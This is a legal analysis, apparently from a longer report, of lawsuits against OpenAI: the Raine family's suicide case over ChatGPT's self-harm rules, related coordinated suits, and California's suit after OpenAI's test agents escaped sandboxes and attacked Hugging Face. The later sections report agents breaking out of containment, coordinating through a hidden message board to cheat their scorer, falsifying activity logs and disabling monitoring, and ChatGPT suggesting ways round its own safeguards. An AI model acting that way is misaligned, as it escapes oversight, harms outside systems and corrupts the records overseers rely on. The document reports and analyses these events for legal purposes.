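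They call the two instructions an "unresolvable contradiction", which overstates the problem, because a model can keep talking to the person while refusing to discuss methods. But it has to keep refusing for as long as the conversation lasts, and OpenAI had told it not to end the conversation.

The lawsuit alleges that in February 2025 OpenAI removed self-harm from its list of "disallowed content". Self-harm is missing from that list in the rules that OpenAI (2025) published, but the May 2024 draft had no such list to remove it from. OpenAI moved the ban to a section headed "Take extra care in risky situations" and kept it at the highest level of authority. The family's lawyers quote the start of that section, where OpenAI tells the model to "try to prevent imminent real-world harm", and describe it as mere urging. The ban comes further down the same section, with another example of ChatGPT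 refusing to discuss methods. The lawyers acknowledge the ban but argue that OpenAI knew it was ineffective.

One example in the February rules may help the family more than the missing list entry. In it, the model tells a suicidal user that it isn't a therapist, encourages the user to find one and gives a crisis line number. OpenAI marked this answer as a violation. Its preferred answer offered more sympathy and the same crisis line. In September 2025 a group of clinicians recommended something close to the rejected answer. They said ChatGPT should immediately state that it isn't human and can't provide the support the user needs, and refer the user to a trusted person or a helpline.

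OpenAI can reasonably argue that "I can't answer that" is a terrible reply to someone in distress. As with Halden's deleted check, much depends on why the company made the edit. The Raines say OpenAI wanted people to use ChatGPT for longer. So far they infer this mainly from the edit's timing, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, and from that model's other features, such as its memory of personal details and its tendency to flatter users. Internal emails could make that inference much stronger or disprove it.

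### Whether the edits changed anything

The dates alone prove little about whether the rule changes affected what happened to Adam. He never used ChatGPT under the 2022 rule, so nobody can compare his use before and after the May 2024 change. His parents say that ChatGPT was discussing methods with him by January 2025, a month before the February revision. His use rose steeply after that revision, but his illness was also getting worse, which might have led him to write more messages under any rules.

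It is also unclear how much the published rules shaped the model. OpenAI used the 2022 document, *Snapshot of ChatGPT model behavior guidelines*, in fine-tuning, the stage of training that teaches ChatGPT how to answer. But when it published the Model Spec in May 2024, it wrote that it had "not yet used" the document in its current form, though parts came from guidance it had used in training. In February 2025 it wrote that its models in public use did "not yet fully reflect" the new text. Because publishing a document doesn't itself change a model, the Raines need OpenAI's internal instructions to its trainers and the dates it updated GPT-4o to show that the edits affected ChatGPT's answers to Adam.

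If the quoted exchanges are accurate, many of ChatGPT's answers broke all three versions of the rules. This weakens the claim that OpenAI instructed ChatGPT to behave as it did, but strengthens the simpler claim that OpenAI released a product that didn't reliably follow the company's safety rules and kept it on the market after learning this.

The family has better evidence for the simpler claim. On the day they sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a post about how ChatGPT handles people in crisis that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that ChatGPT might correctly suggest a hotline at first but much later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. The complaint also cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. On handling requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent in single-question tests but 73.5 per cent in tests with several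 rounds of conversation.

The Raines also allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 per cent confidence, and that ChatGPT's memory recorded his age. No system ended a conversation with him. ChatGPT did refuse to reproduce copyrighted books, which suggests that OpenAI could have made it refuse more firmly in Adam's conversations.

The Raines' lawyers use OpenAI's admission about long conversations to prove what the company knew, but they also call it a distraction from the deleted refusal rule. They may have to choose which to emphasise at trial. The claim based on the admission is easier to prove, but the claim about the deleted rule would make OpenAI look much worse if they can prove it.

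### What the family has to prove

The Raines make seven claims under California law. They allege negligence and strict liability twice each, once for ChatGPT's design and once for the lack of warnings.

| Claim | What the Raines must prove | What the rule changes add |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, under strict liability | ChatGPT is a product and its design helped cause the death. Either it was less safe than ordinary users would expect, or its risks outweighed its benefits | The older refusal rule is a possible safer design |
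| Failure to warn, under strict liability | ChatGPT is a product with a danger that experts knew or could have known about and ordinary users wouldn't recognise. OpenAI gave no adequate warning, and this helped cause the death | Some evidence that OpenAI recognised the danger |
| Negligence | OpenAI owed Adam a duty of care, was careless in its design or warnings, and thereby helped cause the death | Evidence that OpenAI knew of a precaution and gave it up |
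| Wrongful death | One of the wrongs above caused the death. The parents then recover for their own loss | Nothing beyond the claims above |
| Survival action | Adam would have had a claim himself. His parents bring it on his behalf | Possible evidence for punitive damages |

The seventh claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, could lead to a court order changing how ChatGPT works and perhaps a refund of Adam's subscription. In their original complaint, the Raines asked for age verification, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm methods, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025).

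The risk-benefit test for design defects helps the Raines considerably, because once they show that the design helped cause the death, OpenAI has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. OpenAI would presumably point to the many people who find ChatGPT comforting to talk to. The Raines would answer that OpenAI could have kept that benefit while still ending conversations about suicide methods.

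The allegation of intentional misconduct matters mostly for punitive damages. To win them, the family would need clear and convincing evidence that OpenAI meant to cause harm or consciously disregarded people's safety, and that a senior decision-maker was responsible. An edit that kept the ban on enabling self-harm is weak evidence of intent or conscious disregard. It would be strong evidence if OpenAI's files showed that staff had warned that the new wording would endanger suicidal users and that executives approved it anyway.

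OpenAI's later changes may also be used as evidence at trial. The company added parental controls after the family sued. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* reported that work with more than 170 mental health experts had cut unsatisfactory answers by 65 to 80 per cent. In May 2026, its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates to help ChatGPT notice risks that emerge gradually. Courts generally don't let a jury treat an improvement made after an injury as proof of negligence, because that might discourage companies from making improvements. But California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this protection doesn't apply to strict liability. The Raines could therefore use the improvements to argue that a safer ChatGPT had been possible all along.

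### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI wrote that Adam's death, "while devastating, was not caused by ChatGPT", and that he had described recurring suicidal thoughts dating from years before he used it, according to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*. The complaint supports the second point by quoting Adam telling ChatGPT that he had felt this way since he was about 11.

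Adam's earlier illness doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because the Raines have to show that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, not the only one. But a jury may doubt that a different chatbot would have saved him, and courts have long been reluctant to hold anyone responsible for another person's suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court ruled that church counsellors had no duty to refer a suicidal young man to a psychiatrist. OpenAI could compare itself to those counsellors, but the plaintiffs in *Nally* complained mainly that the counsellors had failed to get the young man professional help, while the Raines allege that ChatGPT actively helped Adam plan his death.

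OpenAI also says that ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide* reports. OpenAI filed the full transcripts under seal, so the public has mostly seen passages that one side or the other selected. The two accounts are compatible, because the Raines accept that ChatGPT sometimes mentioned crisis services but say it then carried on answering. If the transcripts confirm this, the repeated referrals may even hurt OpenAI's case, because they suggest its system detected the danger many times.

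OpenAI also argues in its defence that Adam broke its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and prohibit using ChatGPT for self-harm or getting round its safeguards. Its answer to the lawsuit listed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" as possible causes, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called the filing "disturbing". He said OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", as quoted in Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The family also alleges that ChatGPT suggested a way round its own safeguards.

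The published rules help the family most on the question of misuse. In California, misuse is generally a complete defence only if the maker couldn't have foreseen it. OpenAI had told ChatGPT since 2022 to refuse requests for self-harm content, and from May 2024 its published rules included an example of a user admitting to suicidal thoughts, so it can hardly claim that such conversations were unforeseeable. The family can make this point without proving that OpenAI weakened its rules.

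The terms of use also limit OpenAI's liability. That clause may give the company little protection here, because Adam was 16 and minors in California can usually cancel their contracts. His own conduct could still reduce the award if a jury thinks he was partly at fault, though few juries will want to blame a child in his condition.

### A product, a service or speech

Strict liability applies only to products, and OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software based service". National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that a court's agreement with OpenAI on this point would decide the case. That overstates the effect, because the negligence claims don't depend on ChatGPT being a product. But the Raines could no longer shift the burden of proof on ChatGPT's risks and benefits to OpenAI, and they would probably lose much of their ability to use OpenAI's later improvements as evidence.

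Lawyers disagree about what *Garcia*, the Florida case against Character Technologies, decided. National Law Review reports that the judge found that the chatbot was a product, because the family had complained about specific design features. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* says that question was still open when the case settled. Both readings are defensible because the judge was deciding only whether the suit could go ahead, and assumed that the family's allegations were true. A California judge doesn't have to follow her ruling.

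Both sides can draw on *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), in which two people who had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms ate poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product, but suggested that software that fails to work as designed might be. OpenAI can argue that the Raines, like the mushroom eaters, are complaining about words. The Raines can reply that they object to the way OpenAI built ChatGPT to remember, flatter and keep talking. The rule changes support the Raines, because OpenAI's rules set how ChatGPT should behave in every conversation. But those rules also cover what ChatGPT should write, which makes design hard to separate from content.

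The same distinction matters for free speech. The judge in *Garcia* accepted that the company could invoke its users' First Amendment right to receive speech, but she wasn't prepared to hold that a chatbot's output was protected speech. She let most of the claims proceed, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). No human author chose the words that Adam read, which makes protection harder to justify. But if chatbot answers had no protection, a government could punish a company for answers that criticised the government, so higher courts may well look for a position between full protection and none.

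OpenAI also relies on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information someone else supplied. This is its weakest defence, since ChatGPT generates its own answers.

In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube liable for harm to a young user and awarded her millions of dollars. The judge upheld the verdict on 9 June. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* explains that the judge relied on the distinction between design and content, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design features had harmed the user regardless of the content she saw. The verdict shows that a jury can apply this distinction and that large technology companies can lose. It doesn't bind the judge in the ChatGPT cases, and Meta expects to win on appeal.

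The comparison with chatbots is also imperfect. Meta and YouTube mostly carry material that other people post, so they had a stronger argument under Section 230 than OpenAI has. But a jury can't separate ChatGPT's design from its answers as easily as it can separate an endless feed from any one post, because the Raines say the answers harmed Adam.

### The coordinated lawsuits

The Raines' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI, and many others followed. In November 2025 seven plaintiffs asked the California courts to put eight cases, including the Raines', before one judge. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. A San Francisco Superior Court judge granted it on 3 February 2026. *Order Re* (2026) covered twelve cases and paused them until a trial judge took over. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings on the same questions, but it also delayed the Raines' case.

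Five of the original eight cases concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). In four of them, though not the Raines', the families also rely on a California law that makes it a crime to deliberately aid or encourage suicide. If a judge accepts that the law covers a chatbot's answers, those families will find negligence easier to prove. But the law requires deliberate conduct, which is hard to attribute to software, so they may have to prove what OpenAI's employees intended.

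Other plaintiffs survived and are suing over psychological harm. Their cases may be harder to win if their injuries are purely emotional. A federal judge in New York dismissed gambling-addiction claims against DraftKings in December 2025 because New York's product-liability law required a physical injury.

By 1 December 2026, 33 coordinated suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, and the two sides still disputed whether ChatGPT is a product, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). One of the newest suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father told KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that ChatGPT had led Mathias to believe that someone of his character was bound to suffer. The family's allegations, like those in the other suits, are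 untested. Mathias died after OpenAI had introduced parental controls but before it announced the updates of May 2026, so OpenAI could still argue that it has since dealt with some of the problems his family describes.

In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause a related federal suit by the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, allegedly after ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions. His mother's estate is suing separately in the state courts. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) reported that Altman, some employees and OpenAI's investors must also defend the federal case. Seeborg found the two suits different enough for both to proceed, but did not decide whether any of the defendants had done wrong.

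### Altman's personal liability

The Raines seek damages from Altman as well as OpenAI. They allege that he moved up GPT-4o's launch to beat Google by a day, which compressed months of planned safety testing into a week, and that he personally overruled staff who asked for more time. California's suit, covered in the next section, also concerns OpenAI's testing.

To hold Altman personally liable, the Raines have to show that he himself took part in the wrongdoing. *Frances T. v. Village Green Owners Association* (1986) is a helpful precedent for them. The directors of a California housing association ordered a resident to remove outdoor lights she had put up after a burglary, and an intruder attacked her the night she turned the power off. The California Supreme Court allowed her to sue the directors personally, because they allegedly knew of the danger and their own order had made it worse.

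An order to cut safety testing short could fit that pattern. The changes to the self-harm rules are harder to attribute to Altman. The family's lawyers quote him explaining in an interview why OpenAI writes a Model Spec, but this doesn't show that he wrote or approved the wording on self-harm. Their strict-liability claims against him are a poor fit, because strict liability normally falls on the businesses that make and sell a product, not on the people who work for them.

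Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 and is seeking to hold Altman personally liable. The state is relying partly on its consumer-protection law, under which it doesn't have to prove that his decisions caused any particular death. It would generally have to show that he took part in a deceptive or unfair practice, or that he knew about one and had the power to stop it. In its complaint, the state claims direct knowledge only of the defendants' public statements and makes its other allegations on information and belief, so Altman's own assurances about safety may be the state's best evidence. Florida can seek up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, which is trivial for OpenAI but could become a large sum for Altman if a court counted each misled customer as a separate violation.

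Personal liability would give executives a reason to ask harder questions before a launch, since the company's insurance may not cover deliberate wrongdoing. It could also encourage them to avoid learning about problems. Personal liability matters less to the families, because OpenAI can pay far more than Altman can.

### The shooting in British Columbia

On 10 February 2026 a former ChatGPT user carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning" and hadn't told the police. In April victims and their families filed seven suits in federal court in San Francisco, accusing OpenAI of negligence and of supplying a defective product (Michigan Public, 2026).

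Later suits contain a more serious allegation. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI's safety team recommended referring the account to the authorities, but that officials responsible for public relations, including chief global affairs officer Chris Lehane, overruled the team. OpenAI disputes their description of how it made the decision. Edelson is also the lead lawyer in these cases.

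The Raines have to show how a rule affected a model's answers, whereas the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can focus on a decision people made about one account. Negligence may therefore suit the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs better than product liability. If they prove that executives rejected the safety team's recommendation, they won't need an expert to tell the jury that OpenAI recognised the danger.

The families' main difficulty is showing that OpenAI had a legal duty to the victims, because the law doesn't usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. California made an exception for therapists in *Tarasoff* (1976), after a patient told his psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman and then did so. OpenAI isn't a therapist, and even a therapist might not have had a duty to act on a threat against nobody in particular. The families could argue instead that OpenAI took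 on the task of screening for violence and did it badly, but like Ruth, they would have to prove reliance or added danger.

A court that imposed such a duty would also have to decide how serious a conversation must be before a company must call the police. A low threshold would lead companies to report many people who were only venting or writing fiction. Without any duty, a company could identify someone planning a murder, decide not to report it because of the bad publicity, and not be liable to the victims.

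## California's lawsuit over OpenAI's testing

The families suing OpenAI have to connect the company's conduct to a particular death or injury, but a state attorney general can sue over risky or misleading business practices without identifying an injured person. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought such a suit against OpenAI on 16 November 2026, four months after the company's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test.

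Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested dangerous models under tight control but failed to do so. His complaint is not that OpenAI rewrote a policy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI tested tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of exercises that measures how well a model can attack software. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps and uses tools. OpenAI ran each agent in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate it from other agents and outside systems. Hundreds got out and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face. According to KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test or break into another company's servers.

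Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself. OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. It announced the incident on 21 July.

At a security conference in August, OpenAI disclosed that agents had used a secret message board throughout May and June to swap ideas for cheating on their tests, and had eventually reached the internet. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), staff spotted the escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents broke out again two days later and nobody noticed. The first escape may be the most damaging fact in the case, because OpenAI will have to explain why it kept testing after that warning.

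### METR's investigation

OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the non-profit Redwood Research, examine what the agents had done. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August, said that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale.

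Many of the agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of its targets can't be broken into in the way the instructions require. These agents looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them, and METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked. In their written reasoning, agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignment but joined because it might help the group.

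About 7 per cent of the agents also falsified parts of their own activity records, which a court may have to rely on. METR found only small, obvious experiments with the technique, though it couldn't rule out that it had missed subtler ones.

METR had unusually good access for an outside body. OpenAI invited METR's researchers for two days, then twice more to fill gaps they had pointed out, for six days in total. They read about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI said were unredacted and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

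But OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the published report. METR says that, apart from the redactions it describes, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. The two organizations had agreed on seven questions, mostly about how the agents behaved and why. Those questions didn't cover the earlier escapes, the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, the quality of the company's safeguards or the likely effect of its planned fixes. California's case depends heavily on those subjects, so METR's report is much better evidence of what the agents did than of whether OpenAI was careless.

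METR noted that OpenAI had deliberately switched off GPT-5.6 Sol's classifiers for blocking cyberattacks, and thought they would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions. OpenAI can answer that a test of what a model can do is worthless if a filter stops it from trying. That is a good answer, but it means that the sandbox and the staff watching it had to protect everyone else.

The transcripts were so long that METR had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. METR caught the model making errors and couldn't rule out that it had lied. METR also admits that, while drafting, it worried about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, but it stands by its conclusions.

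The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the much fuller inquiry METR wants, which could take months and would trace the misbehaviour back to the model's training. METR's findings also appeared on LessWrong as *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, where one reader criticised OpenAI for imposing restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash.

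### What California alleges

The California Attorney General makes two claims in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. The defendants are OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business; the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls it; and 100 "Does", placeholders that let the state add people or companies later. The state makes its allegations "on information and belief", meaning it thinks they are true but hasn't yet proved them.

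The lawsuit's first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, California's main consumer-protection statute, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards when it experiments with its models, and that it continued these experiments despite evidence that its defences couldn't contain the models. It also accuses OpenAI of misleading people about this conduct.

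The second claim is public nuisance. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that unsafe testing could hurt so many companies, public bodies and ordinary internet users that its benefits to society don't justify the risk. Bonta says an escaped agent might attack targets such as power grids and hospitals.

The state alleges that the Hugging Face incident was one of many. It alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into code databases, informational websites and foreign government databases holding health information, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) notes that this is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers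 had found.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", and his office referred to "at least 80 cyber incidents", according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). But OpenAI reported losing control of agents, and an agent can slip past a restriction without attacking anyone. The state says OpenAI has refused to give details, so outsiders can't tell how many of the 80 incidents were serious.

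Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. He says he received "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. Now that he has sued, he can use the court's powers to get internal documents and sworn testimony. State law hadn't required OpenAI to report the break-in.

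Fifteen state attorneys general have also written to OpenAI, demanding that it preserve evidence, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the kind of testing that led to the breach until it can show that such testing is safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. The last demand is in tension with developers' promises, made in their safety frameworks, to test models for dangerous cyber skills before releasing them. If OpenAI stopped testing altogether, it would know less about the models it sells.

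### The statements the state calls deceptive

The state's lawyers summarise OpenAI's assurances at the start of the complaint. The wording below is the lawyers' own, but the case may depend on exactly what OpenAI wrote.

| What OpenAI told the public, according to the state | What the state alleges |
|---|---|
| It ran experimental tests under strict control and with constant oversight | It ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped |
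| It monitored its models robustly | It found out about the attack from the victim |
| It tested models in secure sandboxes, strong enough to stop them from breaking out and doing damage | Agents broke out repeatedly and reached both outside systems and OpenAI's own |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development | It left safeguards out of experimental models or removed them |

As in the Halden example, the test is whether the statements were likely to mislead the public, so California doesn't have to prove that OpenAI meant to deceive anyone. A judge may dismiss "robust" and "appropriate" as vague praise, but "constant oversight" is a factual claim that is hard to reconcile with agents running unchecked for days. KPBS reports that OpenAI admitted after the attack that it hadn't monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

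OpenAI could argue that nobody buys a ChatGPT subscription because of how the company runs its lab. California's Supreme Court considered a similar issue in *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), a suit over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that the state's laws on misleading business statements could cover what a company says about how it makes its products, and that the First Amendment didn't give Nike's statements the full protection given to political speech. Nike later settled.

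The state also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If it can prove this, the published safety policy would be both evidence of what a careful company would do and a false public description of OpenAI's practice. As with Halden's deleted check, an open announcement would have avoided the false description, but it would not have made the testing safer.

In the complaint, Bonta also cites OpenAI's later publications. In October, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). These publications support the state's claim that the danger continues, but they also make it harder to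 argue that OpenAI was still telling the public in the autumn that everything was under control.

### Counting violations

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation, and California wants that amount from each defendant. If every reported loss of control counts as one violation, then

$$80 \times \$2{,}500 = \$200{,}000$$

for each defendant, or $400,000 for the Foundation and the company together. OpenAI would hardly notice a bill of that size.

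The statute doesn't define a violation, so judges decide in each case what to count as one. The obvious choice for unsafe testing is to count each escape or each unsafe test. California courts have also counted violations by day, document or person in cases about misleading statements.

| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty per defendant |
|---|---|---|
| A reported loss of control | 80 | $200,000 |
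| A day on which a misleading statement stayed online, for one year | 365 | $912,500 |
| A person who received a misleading statement, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

The last two numbers are only illustrations, but courts have used both methods. In 2017 an appeals court upheld a penalty of about $6.8 million against the retailer Overstock for misleading price comparisons. The trial judge had calculated it by the day. In 2022 another appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The trial judge had counted marketing communications and charged $1,250 for each. The appeals court cancelled the rest of the penalty, which was based on sales conversations, because the state hadn't proved what the salespeople said.

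Bonta would therefore have to show how many people OpenAI's assurances reached, and few users read posts about sandboxes. Judges also consider how serious and deliberate the conduct was and how much the defendant can afford. Still, OpenAI probably faces more financial risk from what it told the public about its testing than from the 80 escapes.

The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. A law in force since 2024 lets the attorney general demand such profits even when they didn't come from an identifiable customer. The amount could be far larger than $400,000, but it would be very hard to calculate because a judge would have to decide how much of OpenAI's income came from skimping on testing, even though the model that did most of the damage never went on sale.

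An injunction could matter more than either. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to make OpenAI set up monitoring systems and secure testing environments. OpenAI can change its safety policy on its own, but it would need the court's permission to change an injunction. If it deliberately disobeyed the injunction, the judge could hold it in contempt, and it could face a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, with each day of a continuing breach counted separately.

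The order would be hard to write. A judge can't just tell OpenAI to test safely, because a company has to be able to tell what an injunction requires. The order would have to specify how many people must watch a test, which connections must be cut and when an alert must stop the work. The two sides might well negotiate those details in a settlement, since OpenAI's engineers understand them better than any court does. Hugging Face would get no compensation, because the Unfair Competition Law doesn't provide for damages.

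### OpenAI's reply that California has singled it out

OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri complained that California seemed to be singling the company out for a problem that "every major AI lab" had found, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He pointed out that OpenAI had published technical and independent reports, notified the affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and stopped some training for two weeks.

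He is right that other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic disclosed in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems in four cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Anthropic found that the models had recklessly discounted signs that their surroundings were real. SHOOTonline reported in August that Meta's model had hacked another company after a "misconfiguration" in tests by Irregular, a security firm Meta had hired. In September, the Indian Express reported that Gemini had hacked three companies in the "first known breakout by Google's AI".

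OpenAI's case looks worse in some respects, because its agents broke out of an environment that was supposed to be closed, hundreds of them cooperated, and staff had already caught one escape. But accidentally leaving a hacking test connected to the internet is hardly more careful than failing to contain a very capable attacker. The 80 losses of control don't settle the comparison either, because nobody knows how many Anthropic, Google or Meta would report if they counted the same way.

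Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. Four days before he sued OpenAI, four advocacy groups had prepared their own suit under the same law, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The incidents they list include a false report to the Philadelphia police and access to paywalled vote-count data from Georgia, both of which the groups attribute to Anthropic's models.

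Unlike Bonta, private claimants can sue only if they lost money or property through the unfair practice. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier for advocacy groups to meet in 2023, when it held that a medical association could qualify by diverting staff time to fight a practice that threatened its mission. The four groups will probably make the same argument.

OpenAI's reply is weak as a legal defence. Similar conduct by other companies doesn't excuse its own, and *The T.J. Hooper* shows that an entire industry can be careless at once. Break-ins for which other companies were responsible also don't make OpenAI's statements about its own oversight true. Its policy argument is better. An order against one developer does nothing about the others, and OpenAI is being sued partly over incidents that it disclosed voluntarily. If disclosure leads to a lawsuit, the next company may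 look less hard for escaped agents. Ramakrishnan identified the same problem with safety testing, and it is perhaps the best reason to make reporting compulsory.

### Who is responsible for an attack that nobody ordered

OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that AI agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*. Bonta told reporters that he rejected "the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines", according to Wells (2026) in the *Wall Street Journal* article *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*.

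The absence of a human attacker would matter a great deal in a criminal case, because computer-crime laws generally punish people who knowingly enter a system without permission. It matters less in this lawsuit, because the state is suing over the choices people at OpenAI made to run the tests, switch off the classifiers and rely on that particular sandbox. California's statute against blaming an AI system's autonomy supports the same conclusion, though it was written for cases about harm to the plaintiff, and the state isn't quite a victim.

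OpenAI can argue that it couldn't have predicted what happened. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told CBS News that the attack felt "very weird and unprecedented", and OpenAI's lawyers will surely quote him. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The escapes in May and June favour the state, because OpenAI could tell from them that agents could get out of its sandbox, even if it couldn't foresee 700 of them cooperating against Hugging Face.

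A second difficulty is that the direct victim was another technology company, which could sue on its own behalf. Because a public nuisance has to affect a community, the claim may fail if the court looks only at Hugging Face's servers. Bonta argues that the nuisance is the continuing danger to anyone with a computer connected to the internet. Courts have long accepted that kind of argument about physical dangers. For example, storing explosives in the middle of a city can be a public nuisance before anything explodes.

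The best-known defeats in public nuisance suits were over products that companies had sold, so the mixed record of these suits is less discouraging for California than it looks. Oklahoma's Supreme Court rejected the opioid judgment partly because Johnson & Johnson didn't control its drugs after selling them. A California judge in Orange County also ruled for several opioid makers in 2021, after finding that the local governments hadn't proved that false marketing led to improper prescriptions. OpenAI was running its own models on its own systems, which is much closer to the case of the man with the explosives. Florida's earlier claim over ChatGPT fits nuisance law less easily because it concerns a product that people choose to use. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* calls that claim an unusual approach.

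OpenAI's strongest defense against the nuisance claim may be that the danger has passed. It has deactivated the research model and says it now tests agents in more isolated environments. A court orders a defendant to end a nuisance only if the nuisance is continuing, so the October report about agents disabling their monitoring could matter as much as the July attack.

### The conditions OpenAI accepted in 2025

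Bonta already had an agreement with OpenAI about safety. OpenAI began as a non-profit, and state attorneys general supervise charities to make sure they use their assets for their stated purpose. The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety* explains that California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, both had a say over its plan to restructure. In September 2025 the two attorneys general wrote that safety was part of OpenAI's charitable mission and that their offices would enforce it.

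In October 2025 the attorneys general let OpenAI turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation on several conditions. The non-profit kept control and the power to appoint the company's directors. Those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on questions of safety and security. A Safety and Security Committee of the non-profit's board can require the company to reduce a risk or halt a model's release. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general before it makes significant changes to these arrangements.

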